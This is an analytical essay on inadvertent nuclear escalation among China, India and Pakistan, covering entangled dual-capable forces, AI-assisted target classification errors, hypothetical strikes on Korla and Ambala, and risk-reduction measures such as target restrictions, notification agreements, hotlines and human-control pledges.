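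China may have signalled India through two videos. In the first, released by a state-affiliated outlet in February 2021, Rocket Force soldiers pledge to defend Chinese sovereignty and refer to the Karakoram, the Chinese military's term for the area opposite eastern Ladakh. In the second, broadcast on state television in March, soldiers in radiation masks prepare a DF-31AG intercontinental missile at an altitude of 4,000 metres. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Chinese Nuclear Signaling Towards India in 2021* argues that China meant both videos to pressure India during the talks.

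The case for the February video is reasonable, since it mentions the disputed region, although its main audience was Chinese. The case for the March video is weaker. It depends partly on the claim that a DF-31AG in Qinghai, the probable location, could not reach San Francisco and so must be meant for regional targets. But Kristensen and colleagues think the DF-31AG carries the same missile as the DF-31A, whose range of 11,200 km would cover the roughly 10,500 km from Qinghai to San Francisco.

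South Asian Voices also found no evidence that India's leaders recognized either video as a signal. If China did intend a warning, it may have wrongly believed that India had received it. In a more violent crisis, that misunderstanding might lead Chinese leaders to see India's next move as defiance.

Neither government has published a detailed account of what its satellites and drones detected or missed in 2020, so the public record doesn't show whether better surveillance would have calmed the Ladakh crisis or made it worse. Both countries can see more now. China has launched hundreds of satellites, Chinese companies sell AI-assisted counts of aircraft at foreign air bases, and India has added radar satellites. In a new standoff, Indian analysts would be more likely to spot an exercise like the one in Qinghai, but they would still have to work out whether it was routine training, a message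 to India or a message to the United States.

### Chinese thinking on escalation

Most research on how China might respond to attacks on its nuclear forces concerns a war with the United States. Talmadge's 2017 article warned that Chinese leaders might fear losing their nuclear deterrent during an American conventional campaign. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese strategists for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that the strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war, which would discourage Chinese leaders from even limited nuclear use. China's doctrine included plans for retaliation but no clear plans for a limited first strike. The same strategists were confident that a war with the United States would stay conventional, and Cunningham and Fravel worried that this confidence could lead them to overlook the risk of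 escalation.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Cunningham and Fravel had better evidence of what Chinese strategists thought in peacetime, while Talmadge addressed how leaders' views could change under attack. Leaders who have never seriously considered inadvertent escalation may be calm before a war and badly shaken when they start to lose missiles.

Tong Zhao and Li Bin help explain the confidence described in the volume by Acton and colleagues. China has little direct experience of the nuclear crises that taught Washington and Moscow about the danger of escalation, and secrecy between Chinese institutions has slowed the spread of new ideas. Zhao and Li also show how two governments could see the same strike differently. Chinese experts have argued that China should be ready to attack the American THAAD missile-defence system in South Korea during a war. They would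 expect Washington to find this understandable, but American leaders would probably find it extremely provocative.

India's missile defences could cause a similar misunderstanding. Some Chinese analysts worry that such defences near the border would make China's medium-range missiles less effective and embolden India. Chinese commanders might see the radars that guide these defences as an obvious target for conventional strikes. But if China destroyed the radars, India would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack.

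*At a Crossroads* draws on 2019 interviews with a dozen Chinese academics, analysts and officers. One said that India was "not on the radar screen". Others thought that India wanted nuclear weapons mainly for prestige, that China would stay at least ten years ahead, and that mountain terrain would prevent a large, fast-moving war. The Carnegie Endowment calls the result "decoupled deterrence", in which China builds its forces to counter the United States and India responds to China, but China hardly notices India. The interviewees still worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and about underwater drones that could track missile submarines, and one wondered whether India would consider using nuclear weapons if it were losing territory.

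Chinese thinking about nuclear escalation may have changed since 2019. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) cites a 2024 RAND report suggesting that Chinese experts may no longer believe escalation is almost impossible to control. Some of Cheng's other examples come from two students, one at a civilian university and one at a military academy. Their work shows that people in China can now discuss limited nuclear war, but it is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes.

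### China's early warning and launch posture

China's official policy is to wait for a nuclear attack and then retaliate. In a report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026, China said its forces stay at a "moderate level of alert" in normal times. The Central Military Commission raises the alert level if the country comes under nuclear threat. Outside analysts describe six stages, from daily readiness to a formal launch order from the commission.

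The Pentagon believes China is moving towards what Chinese writers call an early warning counterstrike, in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead exploded. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) relays the first public figures for the speed of China's warning system. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can probably then confirm the alert. If the alert took four minutes, China would have about 26 minutes before impact from an American missile with a 30-minute flight, and about six from a ballistic missile fired from 1,500 km away, which would take about ten minutes to arrive.

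Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting this posture. A 2013 Chinese military textbook described it explicitly and said it would not conflict with no first use. China has since built large early-warning radars at several sites, including Korla, and in December 2024 it test-fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. Kristensen and colleagues also cite a 2021 exercise in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the standard evacuation. The report on the exercise did not say whether the battalion had a nuclear or conventional role.

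There is also evidence against a firm change. The 2020 edition of the textbook left out the early-warning passage and stressed readiness more generally. Fu Cong, then a senior Chinese arms-control official, said that launching on warning would violate no first use. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* finds that China's own statements do not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China could want the new silos and sensors so it can disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without planning to launch on warning. China is clearly acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but there is much less evidence that its leaders have decided to use it.

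China's likely response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces matters more for a war with India. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if that happens. A 2004 Chinese military text lists such attacks among the situations in which China might make nuclear threats, although it also reaffirms no first use. Cheng notes that the analyst Gregory Kulacki thinks the passage may be a bluff to deter conventional attacks. An Indian planner can't safely assume that China would keep its no-first-use pledge after a conventional strike on a nuclear unit.

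### What carries over from the US–China literature

The table gives a judgement on how far the main arguments about a US–China war apply to India.

| Argument about a US–China war | Does it apply to China and India? |
|---|---|
| Conventional strikes could make China fear for its whole deterrent | Barely, because India has too few sensors and missiles to threaten it |
| An attacker could hit dual-use missiles or radars by mistake | Yes, but only if the war spreads far beyond the border |
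| Confidence that war will stay conventional leads to too few precautions | Yes, and more strongly, because Chinese experts take India less seriously |
| The United States might escalate to keep its ability to limit damage | Probably not, because India has no announced plan of this kind |
| A conventional attack could be mistaken for a nuclear one | Yes, in both directions |
| The weaker side has most reason to fear a disarming strike | Yes, but here the weaker side is India |

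Very little direct evidence supports these judgements. China and India have never attacked each other's entangled systems, and few Chinese nuclear experts study South Asia. The interviews predate the Galwan clash. No public source shows which targets the Korla brigade has, how many of its launchers have a nuclear role, or how Chinese leaders would interpret losing them.

### India's exposure to China

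India has more reason than China to worry about losing its deterrent. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that deterrence between the two countries could become unstable if their rivalry grew, because India lacks reliable high-yield thermonuclear weapons and there are doubts about whether its nuclear forces could survive an attack. India's fear of Chinese surveillance probably grew in May 2025, when China reportedly gave Pakistan live data on Indian deployments. If so, China can presumably track Indian forces for its own purposes too. No public evidence shows how well Chinese software would recognise an Indian nuclear launcher.

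India has 32 launchers for the three Agni missiles that could reach Beijing from its north-east. Even with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, China would be unlikely to destroy them all, and it has no obvious reason to try. India's leaders might still fear that too few would survive to deter a much larger power.

India has responded by making its forces readier and harder to destroy. South Asian Voices (2026) reported that India's canister missiles cut launch time from hours to minutes. Das (2025) argues that competition with China, more than with Pakistan, is now changing India's nuclear and conventional postures. O'Donnell found that the 2017 Doklam standoff had already intensified the security dilemma between the two countries.

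A canister missile can move and fire quickly, so its owner has less reason to panic in a crisis. But its opponent gets less warning and can't easily see whether it carries a warhead. CISS's *India's Nuclear Modernization and Strategic Stability of South Asia*, a Pakistani analysis, stresses only the danger, arguing that deploying such missiles in a conflict could worsen the "use it or lose it" dilemma. That argument is stronger for missiles at a known garrison than for missiles that have already dispersed.

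Keeping weapons at higher readiness may also require looser control over them. South Asian Voices argues that submarine crews, and Chinese missile units that must launch on warning, would need some authority or physical ability to fire without waiting for every level of command. Cheng doubts that Xi would give up any control, because Xi has centralised power and repeatedly purged the Rocket Force. China could also copy the American system, in which one leader decides and crews carry out the order quickly.

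### A hypothetical Indian strike on Korla

Korla has two possible targets, the early-warning radar and the 646th missile brigade. Kristensen and colleagues say the brigade was the first Chinese unit confirmed to have both nuclear and conventional missions. The brigade's DF-26s can't reach the American bases on Guam, more than 6,000 km away, so India is a much more likely target for them.

Suppose that fighting in Ladakh spreads and a DF-26 brigade at Korla hits Indian airfields with conventional warheads. India decides to attack the launchers. The brigade has fired only conventional missiles so far, so Indian software trained on those launches labels the remaining launchers conventional too, even though some of them have a nuclear role.

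India would first have to reach its targets. Its Pralay missile could cover only about half the distance from the border. India could send aircraft deep into China, use a longer-range cruise missile, or put a conventional warhead on one of its longer-range ballistic missiles. *At a Crossroads* suggests that Agni-II, which has the range, may be dual-capable. Chinese radar operators could not tell whether an incoming Agni carried a nuclear or conventional warhead, just as Indian operators could not tell with a DF-26. A cruise missile would avoid some of that confusion, but Chinese early-warning satellites might not detect it, and the first sign of an attack could be the explosion.

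Suppose the strike destroys several launchers and damages the radar. The missile losses alone should not make China fear for its deterrent. If the roughly 100 warheads for the DF-26 were spread evenly across the missile's eight brigades, Korla's share would be about a dozen, or 2 per cent of China's stockpile. Those warheads would probably be stored elsewhere unless China had already raised its alert level.

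China's low opinion of India leaves it badly prepared for a crisis, but could also help by making it slower to conclude that India is hunting its nuclear forces. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see a 1 per cent chance of such a hunt. Suppose also that a deliberate hunt would certainly destroy a nuclear launcher, while a purely conventional campaign would do so one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the loss of a launcher would raise their suspicion to about 9 per cent. If they had started at 10 per cent, it would rise to 53 per cent.

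Losing the radar is more worrying because China would have only its satellites to warn of an attack from that direction, and a false satellite alarm would be harder to disprove. The damage might also affect China's defences against other nuclear powers. Chinese analysts already fear that defence cooperation is drawing India towards the United States, so they might ask whether Washington had supplied the coordinates. A strike that seemed minor in a war with India would seem much more serious if they thought it was the start of an American campaign.

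China would most likely respond with more conventional missiles, since it has plenty of them and little reason to take nuclear risks against a weaker opponent. It might also raise its nuclear alert level and disperse other DF-26 brigades. Indian satellites would then detect possibly nuclear-armed launchers leaving their garrisons, and India would have to decide whether to disperse its own launchers.

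### A hypothetical Chinese strike on Ambala

The reverse case is easier to imagine, because China already has suitable missiles and some reports suggest that its strategists have considered early strikes on Indian air bases. *At a Crossroads* gives the example of Ambala, an air force station in northern India with dual-capable weapons. A DF-26 launched from Korla, about 1,500 km away, could reach it in about ten minutes. As with the BrahMos strikes on Pakistan, the explosion would probably reveal whether the warhead was nuclear before India could order nuclear retaliation.

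The loss of a few nuclear-capable aircraft at Ambala would not cripple India's deterrent, because India relies on longer-range missiles to threaten eastern China. India's leaders would be more worried if Chinese missiles also hit an Agni garrison, a command post or several air-defence radars. China might have chosen each target for conventional military reasons, but together the attacks would look like preparation for a disarming strike. India would have much better grounds for that fear than China would after losing launchers at Korla.

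Submarines would add to the suspicion. Chinese attack submarines in the Indian Ocean could threaten India's few missile submarines, even if China had sent them to hunt other ships. Some Chinese strategists worry that India would send attack submarines into the South China Sea, where China's missile submarines mainly operate.

India would probably disperse its Agni missiles and send any available missile submarine to sea. These steps would be meant for China, but Pakistan would see them too.

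### How the rivalry reaches Pakistan

Surveillance that India builds against China also covers Pakistan. A satellite in low orbit can pass over Xinjiang and Pakistan on the same day, and India can't promise to switch it off in between. Sensors that are far too few to find missiles across a country as large as China could be much more useful against Pakistan's smaller force, which is close to India. The same applies to missiles, since an Agni-P could hit targets in either country.

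Many Chinese experts don't publicly acknowledge this effect. One academic told the Carnegie Endowment that improvements in India's arsenal were "not a concern for China, only for Pakistan". But China's build-up is one reason for those improvements. South Asian Voices describes a chain in which China responds to the United States, India to China, and Pakistan to India, and suggests that Pakistan might eventually spread authority over its nuclear weapons more widely in peacetime. It adds that pressure does not always pass directly from one country to the next. Pakistan's arsenal has stayed the same size while India's and China's have grown, so the effect on its size is not yet visible.

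The chain could be most dangerous when two crises overlap. If China were preparing for a war over Taiwan, its DF-26 exercises might be meant for American forces, but India could take them as a threat if it were already in a border standoff with China. If India then raised the readiness of its missiles, Pakistan might think it was the target. Better surveillance would let each country see more of these movements, but not the reasons for them.

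Mistakes could also spread from China to Pakistan. Suppose Chinese software detects Agni launchers leaving a garrison and wrongly labels them as heading west. If China passes only the label to Pakistan, Pakistani officers can't check it against the original images. India might also attack or jam the Chinese systems that supply Pakistan with data, which would bring China into a war it had not joined. Accurate Chinese data could instead show Pakistan that a feared Indian attack was not happening. China's early-warning satellites could be especially useful for that, but there is no public evidence that China shares their warnings with Pakistan.

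## Choosing measures to lower the risk

A government can interrupt the path to nuclear use at any step of the event tree. It can make a conventional campaign less likely to hit a nuclear asset, help the victim recognise a mistake, or slow the move to nuclear readiness. Every measure has a drawback, usually less military effectiveness or less secrecy. Some also depend on the rival's trust. For example, a promise to spare certain sites reassures a rival only if the rival believes it. But if Indian officers check each target twice, the checks protect Pakistani launchers even though Pakistan can't confirm them and may doubt they happen.

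In 2019 Acton thought unilateral steps were the most promising, because relations between the United States, Russia and China were too poor for joint ones. India and Pakistan are in a similar position. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), they had signed no new nuclear agreement for 17 years and held no nuclear dialogue for a decade.

### Steps a state can take alone

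| Measure | What it interrupts | Main cost | Must a rival trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict strikes on dual-use targets | Hitting a nuclear asset | Some conventional threats survive | No |
| Require independent sources before such strikes | Hitting a nuclear asset | Time, during which a launcher may escape | No |
| Audit old target data | Hitting a nuclear asset | Staff time | No |
| Keep warheads apart from launchers | Losing a warhead with its launcher, and rapid nuclear use | Slower retaliation and exposed depots | Partly |
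| Train leaders on entanglement | Misreading a loss | Very little | No |
| Separate nuclear from conventional units | Hitting a nuclear asset | Duplicate forces that are easier to identify | Yes |

Standing orders could restrict strikes on early-warning radars, nuclear headquarters and garrisons with a possible nuclear role without banning them, by requiring a political leader's approval for each strike. The military disadvantage of such a restriction depends on what else the armed forces can do. Acton gives the example of the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. A larger force there would reduce the need for those strikes, although Russia would find it provocative. India may have lost aircraft on 7 May 2025 because it spared Pakistan's air defences. Its air force is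 more likely to accept such a restriction again if it can fire missiles from beyond the range of those defences.

South Asian Voices proposes that operators confirm dual-use and dual-capable targets with several sources. Suppose a second, independent source catches 80 per cent of the nuclear launchers that a classifier has mislabelled, and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the strikes on conventional ones. In the earlier classifier example, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher in 40 strikes would fall from 67 to about 22 per cent. An analyst's report that relied on the classifier's label would bring no such gain.

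If the extra check takes 15 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be ten kilometres away by the end. Commanders will be tempted to skip the check unless a drone can follow the launcher. The rule is easier to keep for garrisons, radars and headquarters, which will still be there afterwards.

South Asian Voices also calls for armed forces to regularly audit and revalidate their archived target data, citing the school at Minab. Auditors could start with sites whose role may have changed recently, such as any garrison that Pakistan has transferred to its Army Rocket Force Command. Armed forces could also program their software not to propose strikes that rely on records older than a set limit. An audit is cheap and reveals nothing to the enemy, but it has to happen in peacetime and can't account for units that have just moved.

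Keeping warheads apart from launchers limits the harm from a mistake the other checks miss. If a launcher is struck by mistake, its owner loses a vehicle and a missile but no warhead, and needs hours to arm its other launchers, which gives both governments time to find out what happened. However, the depots that hold the warheads become the most valuable targets in the country, especially if there are only a few, and moving warheads out of them in a crisis may look like preparation for nuclear use. India seems to be moving away from storing warheads separately. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* notes that canisters allow India to fit warheads to its mobile missiles in advance. Pakistan would have little reason to trust an assurance that a canister held no warhead.

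Training is the simplest measure on Acton's list. Leaders who know that an enemy may hit a dual-use radar for conventional reasons may react less drastically to losing one, and may hesitate before attacking one themselves. Acton suggests making a senior official, such as the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, responsible so that war plans and purchases also reflect this lesson. Backup communications would be a useful purchase because they would help a government under attack count its surviving launchers.

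### The separation dilemma

Separating nuclear from conventional forces means giving them different units and bases, and if possible different vehicles. This lets an enemy avoid hitting the nuclear launchers, but it also helps the enemy find them if it wants to destroy them.

The illustrative table below compares a small and a large force, each with one nuclear launcher for every four conventional ones. In a conventional campaign, the attacker strikes 40 launchers. In a disarming attack, it fires 60 weapons, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. The attacker has located every launcher but can tell which are nuclear only if their owner has separated them from the conventional ones.

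| | Small force: 20 nuclear, 80 conventional | Large force: 200 nuclear, 800 conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launchers hit by mistake, if mixed | 8 (40% of the nuclear force) | 8 (4%) |
| Nuclear launchers hit by mistake, if separated | None | None |
| Nuclear launchers that survive a disarming attack, if mixed | About 9 | About 189 |
| Nuclear launchers that survive a disarming attack, if separated | Almost certainly none | About 146 |

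The large force should separate. It would lose 43 more launchers in a disarming attack but still have plenty left to retaliate with, and it would no longer risk losing any by mistake. The small force faces a much harder choice because both dangers are greater for it. Eight mistaken hits would destroy two fifths of its nuclear launchers, and its leaders could easily take that for a disarming attack. But if it separates, the attacker can aim three weapons at each nuclear launcher and has about a 98 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98).

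That result depends on the attacker having found every launcher. If it can find only a quarter of them, about 15 nuclear launchers survive whether the small force is mixed or separated. With a mixed force, the attacker finds 25 launchers, five of them nuclear, and has enough weapons to fire at least two at each. With a separated force, it also finds five nuclear launchers and attacks only those. Mixing therefore protects a nuclear force only when the attacker can find more launchers than it has weapons to destroy.

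For Pakistan, the case for separating nuclear from conventional forces changes as a crisis develops. Once its launchers have dispersed, India would probably have more trouble finding them than supplying enough weapons to attack them, so Pakistan would lose little by separating its forces. In peacetime, most of the launchers are in garrisons that India can watch, and mixing makes an attack on them harder to plan. Better Indian surveillance would strengthen the case for mixing, at least in the view of Pakistani planners. However, Pakistan's growing force of conventional Fatah missiles makes separation easier by helping it relieve nuclear units of their conventional missions.

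China could separate its DF-26 brigades into nuclear and conventional ones without any danger from India, which has too few sensors and missiles to exploit knowing which are which. But China plans mainly against the United States, whose forces could make far better use of that information. China would also lose the protection that mixing may give its conventional missiles.

A state could also separate its forces without marking individual launchers, by reserving a large zone for its nuclear units and keeping conventional launchers out. Suppose the zone covers 10,000 square kilometres. An enemy trying to avoid nuclear launchers would know to stay away, but would not know where the launchers were. If each nuclear warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, covering the zone would take more than 350 warheads, well above India's stockpile of about 190. But the enemy could concentrate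 its satellites and drones on the zone, and it would stop respecting the zone as soon as it saw a conventional missile fired from inside.

### Lists of forbidden targets

A state can keep a private list of enemy sites that its forces must not strike without special approval. The list reveals nothing, but it includes only sites that the state's intelligence services have found. A list supplied by the enemy could be more accurate, but the enemy would have to disclose its own sites.

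Disclosing a well-known site adds almost no risk. India already knows where Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division is, and commercial satellites can photograph China's large radar at Korla. Disclosing a hidden warhead depot is riskier. A country with many depots could tolerate revealing one, but a country with a small arsenal might expose a tenth of its warheads by doing so. Small nuclear powers should therefore list only sites that their rivals have certainly found.

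Bases that hold both nuclear and conventional forces are harder to protect by agreement. India would not agree to spare the whole of Masroor air base, because Pakistan could then fly conventional missions from it in safety. It might agree to spare the possible nuclear weapons store five kilometres away. Officers and software must also not treat a site's absence from a list of protected sites as permission to strike it, since the most secret sites would not be listed.

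Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by naming categories of targets instead of specific places. South Asian Voices suggests that India and Pakistan develop a shared understanding of which kinds of targets are especially sensitive. They could agree, for example, that each would regard an attack on a nuclear headquarters as an attack on its deterrent. Such an agreement would warn each side without revealing coordinates, but planners would still have to work out which buildings it covered.

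### The India–Pakistan agreements

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of protected sites every year since 1992. The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), as published by NTI, bars each country from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and any other installation with nuclear materials "in any form", which, read literally, could include a warhead store. According to NTI's overview of the agreement, however, the lists cover civilian facilities, each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, and there is no way to check compliance.

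The agreement survived the conflict of May 2025. Some experts McClafferty interviewed believe it prevented attacks on sensitive nuclear sites. That is hard to prove, because both governments had other reasons not to bomb a reactor so close to their own people. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that they exchanged lists on 1 January 2026 for the 35th year in a row.

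The agreement did little about entanglement, however. Air bases, warning radars and command posts don't normally contain nuclear material, so it did not protect Nur Khan. It also bans only actions aimed at a nuclear installation, so it would not cover an accident like the one that may have happened in the Kirana Hills. Extending the agreement to headquarters and radars whose locations are already public would protect some of the entangled sites while revealing little secret information.

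The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* between India and Pakistan, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, reduces the chance that one side will mistake a test for an attack. Each country must give at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, and the planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres away.

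The India-Pakistan missile notification pact does not cover cruise missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*, Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing, and a Pakistani diplomat explained that the limits reflected reservations on both sides. Compliance has gaps even for ballistic missiles. The Stimson Center reports that India gave no notice of a submarine-launched test in 2016 and that neither country announces its tests of short-range missiles in advance.

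India and Pakistan notify each other before ballistic missile tests. Including cruise missiles would be worthwhile because it would help Pakistan distinguish a planned BrahMos test from a real attack, though India would have to disclose each test three days in advance. The Stimson Center argues that this change would have left Pakistan better prepared for the BrahMos misfire of 2022. But India blamed that launch on a malfunction during maintenance, and it could not have given notice of an accident.

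On 24 April 2025, after the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan said it might suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, which left the nuclear ones in doubt. It nevertheless issued a public warning to pilots about a planned missile test. South Asian Voices (2025) took this as a sign that Pakistan was still following the 2005 agreement. The warning is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show whether Pakistan also sent India the separate notice that the agreement requires.

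The 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, also published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires India and Pakistan to tell each other immediately about any nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war. Each must also act in ways the other is less likely to misinterpret. No known accident has tested these rules. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) announced an extension to 2022, and both governments would have to agree to any further extension.

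The duty to call also has a gap when it comes to dual-capable weapons. India regards BrahMos as conventional, so it could argue that a misfire doesn't involve nuclear weapons and creates no duty to call. But Pakistan would most need the call if its officers considered the missile dual-capable. The two countries could close this gap by requiring notice whenever any missile accidentally crosses the border, whatever its warhead.

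### Hotlines

The two armies' directors general of military operations share a hotline, and a separate one connects the two foreign secretaries. As far as the Stimson Center could establish in 2024, the foreign secretaries had never used theirs in a crisis, and India did not use it after the 2022 misfire. McClafferty reports that both armies kept using the military hotline throughout the 2025 conflict, although they had stopped using it in some earlier crises because each side feared deception. Its main weakness is that the officers on the line can't agree to a ceasefire until their political leaders have decided to seek one. The International Crisis Group (2025) therefore called for a discreet channel at the highest political level.

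South Asian Voices proposes using the existing hotlines to clarify ambiguous incidents quickly, and SIPRI suggests hotlines dedicated to AI-related operations. A separate AI hotline seems unnecessary, because it may be unclear in the first minutes of an incident whether software caused the mistake.

An apology from India would not prove much, whatever line it used. In the earlier example of five strikes, Pakistan's suspicion that India was deliberately hunting its nuclear launchers stood at 46 per cent after it lost one. Suppose that India would certainly call to apologise if the strike was a mistake, but would also call in 80 per cent of cases if it was deliberate, to deceive Pakistan. The call would lower Pakistan's suspicion only to about 41 per cent. Now suppose that India also stops striking launchers for several hours, which it would do in 90 per cent of cases if the strike was a mistake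 but only 10 per cent if it was deliberate. The pause alone would lower the suspicion from 46 to about 9 per cent. It is reassuring because it gives the remaining launchers time to escape, which would undermine a disarming attack.

### The gap between China and India

China and India have no comparable nuclear agreements. Their border agreements limit the use of firearms, and one from 1996 lists surface-to-surface missiles among the weapons to be reduced or limited near the Line of Actual Control. None of them covers nuclear sites or nuclear accidents. Chinese governments have avoided formal nuclear talks with India, partly because such talks might imply that they accept it as a nuclear-weapon state. India is not one of the five such states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

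China could still make some useful statements on its own. It could declare that its no-first-use pledge applies on disputed territory, as Chinese experts already say in private. This would not weaken China militarily, and it would address a specific Indian doubt even if India remained sceptical. Giving notice of large missile exercises would help Indian analysts recognise routine training, but would require more openness than China usually allows.

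SIPRI proposes agreements on behaviour, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and sees a need to reduce encounters between submarines. A rule against trailing missile submarines would especially benefit India, which may have only one armed submarine at sea. But neither side could easily verify compliance, because a navy that complained of being followed would reveal how well it could detect the follower.

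### Pledges on human control

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is not a treaty, and it doesn't define human control or provide a way to check it.

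Two months earlier, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the countries that endorsed a Blueprint for Action at the REAIM summit on responsible military AI. It too calls for human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, India has yet to take a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Some countries without nuclear weapons object to such pledges because they fear that insisting on a human decision makes nuclear use by humans seem legitimate.

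In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which goes further than the Lima statement by calling for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. The votes against included those of France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

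### What human control of launches leaves out

A war between entangled forces could turn nuclear even if every state kept these pledges. Suppose Indian software labels a Pakistani nuclear launcher as conventional, and an Indian officer approves a strike on it. Pakistan's leaders take the loss as the start of a disarming attack, discuss it and order a nuclear strike. Humans make every decision about nuclear weapons in this example, but the software's error comes earlier, in a conventional operation that the pledges don't cover. Resolution 80/23 would apply to AI inside Pakistan's nuclear command system, but not to Indian software that chooses conventional targets.

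Rules for conventional weapons are also looser. SIPRI contrasts two American standards. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. For autonomous weapons in general, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UN negotiations on autonomous weapons have not closed this gap. They ended in November 2026 with a weakened text after opposition from big arms producers including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to a system that only recommends targets to an officer.

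Several proposals from 2026 still focus on nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for the major nuclear powers to commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. It acknowledges that a human in the loop is not enough, because software can distort the information and options that leaders receive. It also says India used AI-enabled autonomous weapons to attack nuclear-related sites in 2025, but public evidence doesn't show that AI chose those targets.

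The firebreak idea would be more useful against inadvertent escalation if states also applied it to conventional targeting. Software could block any target near a suspected nuclear site, and any launcher of a dual-capable type, until a senior officer had seen the original evidence and approved the strike. A conventional strike that might hit a nuclear weapon would then need almost as much human control as a nuclear launch. India, Pakistan and China could each adopt this rule without waiting for the others. The rule would slow strikes against some of the enemy's most useful missiles. Automation bias would remain a danger unless the senior officer had enough time and independent evidence to overrule the software.

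Other governments could not inspect that software, so they would have little reason to trust a promise about it. Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania research centre looking for AI agreements that China and the United States might accept, offers a partial solution. Much military AI has commercial origins, so some of the standards and tests for it are already public, and an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a secret programme. India and Pakistan could, for example, agree on a common test of how targeting software handles a launcher that might carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Each would run the test privately, so the other would still have to take the result on trust, but both armies would have had to look for the error before a war.
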